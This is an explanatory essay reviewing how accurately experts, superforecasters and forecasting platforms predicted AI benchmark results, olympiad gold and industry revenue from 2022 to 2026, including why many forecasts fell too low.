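After the first results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons, in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He and his research group spent an hour on the forecasts and used several approaches to forecast results on MATH.

The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would lead to 85% if it continued. Gains on a benchmark usually slow after a large early one, so he assumed 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. He then considered how to improve on Minerva. The 62-billion-parameter version produced a correct solution in at least one of 256 attempts for at least 68% of problems, so a better way of choosing among attempts could add up to 25 points. He also considered more mathematical text, better prompts and a model trained with Chinchilla's balance of size and data. From all these he again estimated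 71%, provided that a large organisation worked on the problem. He gave a 12% chance of no significant progress, because leading language models appeared less than twice a year.

He then moved his forecast slightly towards the median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. His final median was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%.

Chinchilla had the highest overall score on MMLU, but Minerva did much better on science and mathematics. A model with the strengths of both would score about 74%. He also allowed for further progress, so his median forecast was 82%.

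Both results were close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast distributions. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. Both scores came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further on mathematics for the MATH result.

He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He attributed about 9 points of the gain on MATH to GPT-4's size and its better balance of size and data, and another 8 to training on worked solutions. OpenAI had a model write solutions to practice problems, kept those that reached the right answer and trained GPT-4 on them, although it only wanted to make the layout consistent. Both figures are guesses, because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data. Steinhardt had expected better step-by-step reasoning to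 help, but mainly through prompts. He had forgotten that a larger model would probably also train on more text, and that a new model could be worse in some respects, such as having less training on mathematics specifically.

The contest rules also mattered a good deal. OpenAI had trained a separate model to judge each solution, which raised the score by about another 10 points, but that gain didn't count because the judging model had trained on data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% when it could run code, which the rules didn't allow either. Its score in the summer of 2023 was between 70% and 84%, depending on what counts as the model's own ability.

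### Metaculus, Hypermind and the experts

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU was only 72.5%, lower than the score that combining two existing models could have achieved. They also had an extra month to make their forecasts. One participant suggested that less informed contestants stayed close to the current record because Hypermind displayed it.

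This ranking rests on only two questions, and the person who made it was also one of the forecasters being ranked. Because the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030 rather than 2023, he had to compare its forecasts with what Metaculus users later expected for 2024. Still, the ranking reversed his impression from the year before that experts were worse than the generalists. He suggested that experts who register forecasts may be better than average, and that people think harder about a number they will publish than about a casual remark.

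Some people also had inside information. One forecaster, who took part in both Hypermind and the tournament, skipped the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's score many months before OpenAI announced it. Outsiders were in effect predicting when OpenAI would publish a result it already had.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They made forecasts, tried to change each other's minds, and then revised their forecasts. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

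The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* For the benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the real one. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
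|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave less than even odds to all four outcomes, and each time AI did better than they expected. None of the experts' numbers is a serious error by itself, since a good forecaster will sometimes give 20% to something that happens. The superforecasters' numbers are harder to defend, because they initially put a 95% chance on the best MATH score in 2024 being below 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at around the time they were answering.

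Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. The typical individual in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who has learned to expect little change will do well on most such questions but badly on a benchmark whose record has just risen sevenfold. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

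Persuasion didn't always make the forecasts more accurate. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100 million to $180 million, but training costs passed the lower figure by 2023. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence article pointed out that the experts had started with a much higher forecast and lowered it after the discussion.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

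Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also made predictions about the Olympiad, after arguing over whether AI would progress gradually. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% of the school students who enter win gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would earn a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest through 2025.

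Christiano's 8% was higher than his 4% largely because a program might have a lucky year. Existing methods could already solve many geometry problems and certain kinds of inequality by long calculation, and in some years a contestant can win gold by solving only four problems. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought these specialised methods made gold much more likely than Christiano did.

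By the summer of 2024 Google's AlphaProof, a specialised system, had solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted shortly before the 2025 contest that no AI had yet reached gold. That July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind had done so. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a post of the same title that Google and OpenAI had both scored 35 out of 42, solving every problem except the sixth. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the company's experimental reasoning model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools, and owed its result to general rather than task-specific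 methods.

Christiano conceded. Under the logarithmic score, Yudkowsky did one bit better than Christiano because he had given an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have done only about an eighth of a bit better, since he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Yudkowsky did almost three bits better than the superforecasters, who had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold.

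Even so, this was one event, and Christiano had warned beforehand that the bet was mainly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men had thought a gold medal would probably not happen. Neither system solved the sixth problem, usually the hardest, so the contest did not count against Christiano's 4% forecast. He had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

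### A good year for forecasters

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to predict results for the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people. Most were fairly new to the field. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

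| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

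These benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than Hypermind's in 2021, but the median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents expected the tasks to be hard and didn't extend the trend, while others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, and the two errors offset each other in the combined median. The review's author also overreacted to o3, thinking in May 2025 that even 75% was a reasonable forecast for the end of the year.

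Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these contained the result, compared with 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. These figures don't quite measure calibration, because respondents were all forecasting the same result on each question and tended to be right or wrong together. Only about a third of respondents gave valid intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. Still, the figures suggest that respondents were fairly realistic about their uncertainty on benchmarks and much too confident about revenue.

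People who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them earlier, though the difference could easily be chance.

### Falling behind again in 2026

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, reached a less flattering conclusion about the year and a half up to October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared many people's forecasts, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with the results.

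In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel. Models passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average, but models reached 53% a year early. His forecast for the length of software tasks that models could complete was better. He expected about six hours by the end of 2026, while most of the panel expected three, which models passed in the spring.

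By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for expecting very fast progress, underestimated revenue. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But overall, events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in that scenario.

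Mathematics was the largest surprise. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

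He gave two further reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, which treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, although it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

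Todd's evidence comes from an unusually fast period, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. The outcomes fell within his intervals for three of his five formal forecasts, and both misses were on benchmarks. Even so, the expert panel was strikingly more cautious than the AI Digest survey's respondents, who had predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. More than six months after that survey, most of the panel expected a lower score even for the end of 2026.

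Forecasters did not improve steadily. They did well in 2023, after Minerva had raised their expectations, and in 2025, after o3 had raised them again. In between, and again in 2026, many expected the pace to return closer to normal. Todd says he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, but most of those forecasts cover less than a year.

### Forecasts that were too high

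In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus about AI benchmarks, computing hardware, publications and the economy. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy reviewed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. He found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because opposite errors cancelled out. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications. Economic measures were also slightly below the forecasts, though the difference could be chance.

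Forecasts on the AI questions had an average logarithmic score of 0.7 bits, compared with about 2.2 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. This means they typically gave the real outcome about 1.6 times the probability that an even spread would have given it, compared with about 4.5 times for all questions of this type. A Metaculus employee objected that many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site and makes them harder.

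Some of the overestimates had little to do with AI. The pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners raised the price of graphics chips, so a given sum bought less computing power than forecasters expected. One measure of computing power ranked supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months can depend on the timing of conference deadlines.

An earlier review of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak signs that people expected too much progress. In 2022, a commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cited the review as a reason not to conclude too much from MATH and MMLU. The warning was reasonable, but benchmark forecasts made that year also turned out too low.

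Later overestimates mostly concerned effects outside the laboratory. AI Digest readers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach a yearly rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026. He says this is the one forecast that might prove too optimistic, though the outcome should still fall within his interval. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. That may also have been too high, since Anthropic seems to have spent less than that on most of its 2026 models.

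The political commentator Richard Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were clearly right, but that the economic transformation some of them also predicted has not happened. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed had not expected large effects on employment or GDP by 2026, so this counts against a few prominent predictions more than against the contests.

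### The choice of questions

The number of underestimates also depends on which benchmarks the organisers chose. A useful contest question needs a score that could change noticeably within a few years, which rules out tests that models have nearly solved and tests on which they are likely to score zero for a decade. Organisers therefore tend to choose tests near the start of a steep rise, where a forecaster who is slightly wrong about the timing will be very wrong about the score. MATH shows that they don't do this deliberately, since some researchers thought it was hopelessly difficult, but contests on it began just before better training text and written-out reasoning started to work.

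The form of the questions adds to this effect. They are usually about the best score anyone has reported, which can only rise. If several companies try different methods, only the most successful one counts. A forecaster who is right about the typical new model will still underestimate the record if she forgets that many teams are trying to beat it.

Many of the misses also have the same cause. Minerva's results exceeded the Hypermind and Samotsvety forecasts and the superforecasters' initial estimates, but counting this as three separate surprises makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The errors in the 2016 AI Impacts survey were more balanced, partly because it also covered robotics and games, so it could capture excessive optimism about robots that forecasts of language benchmarks alone could not.
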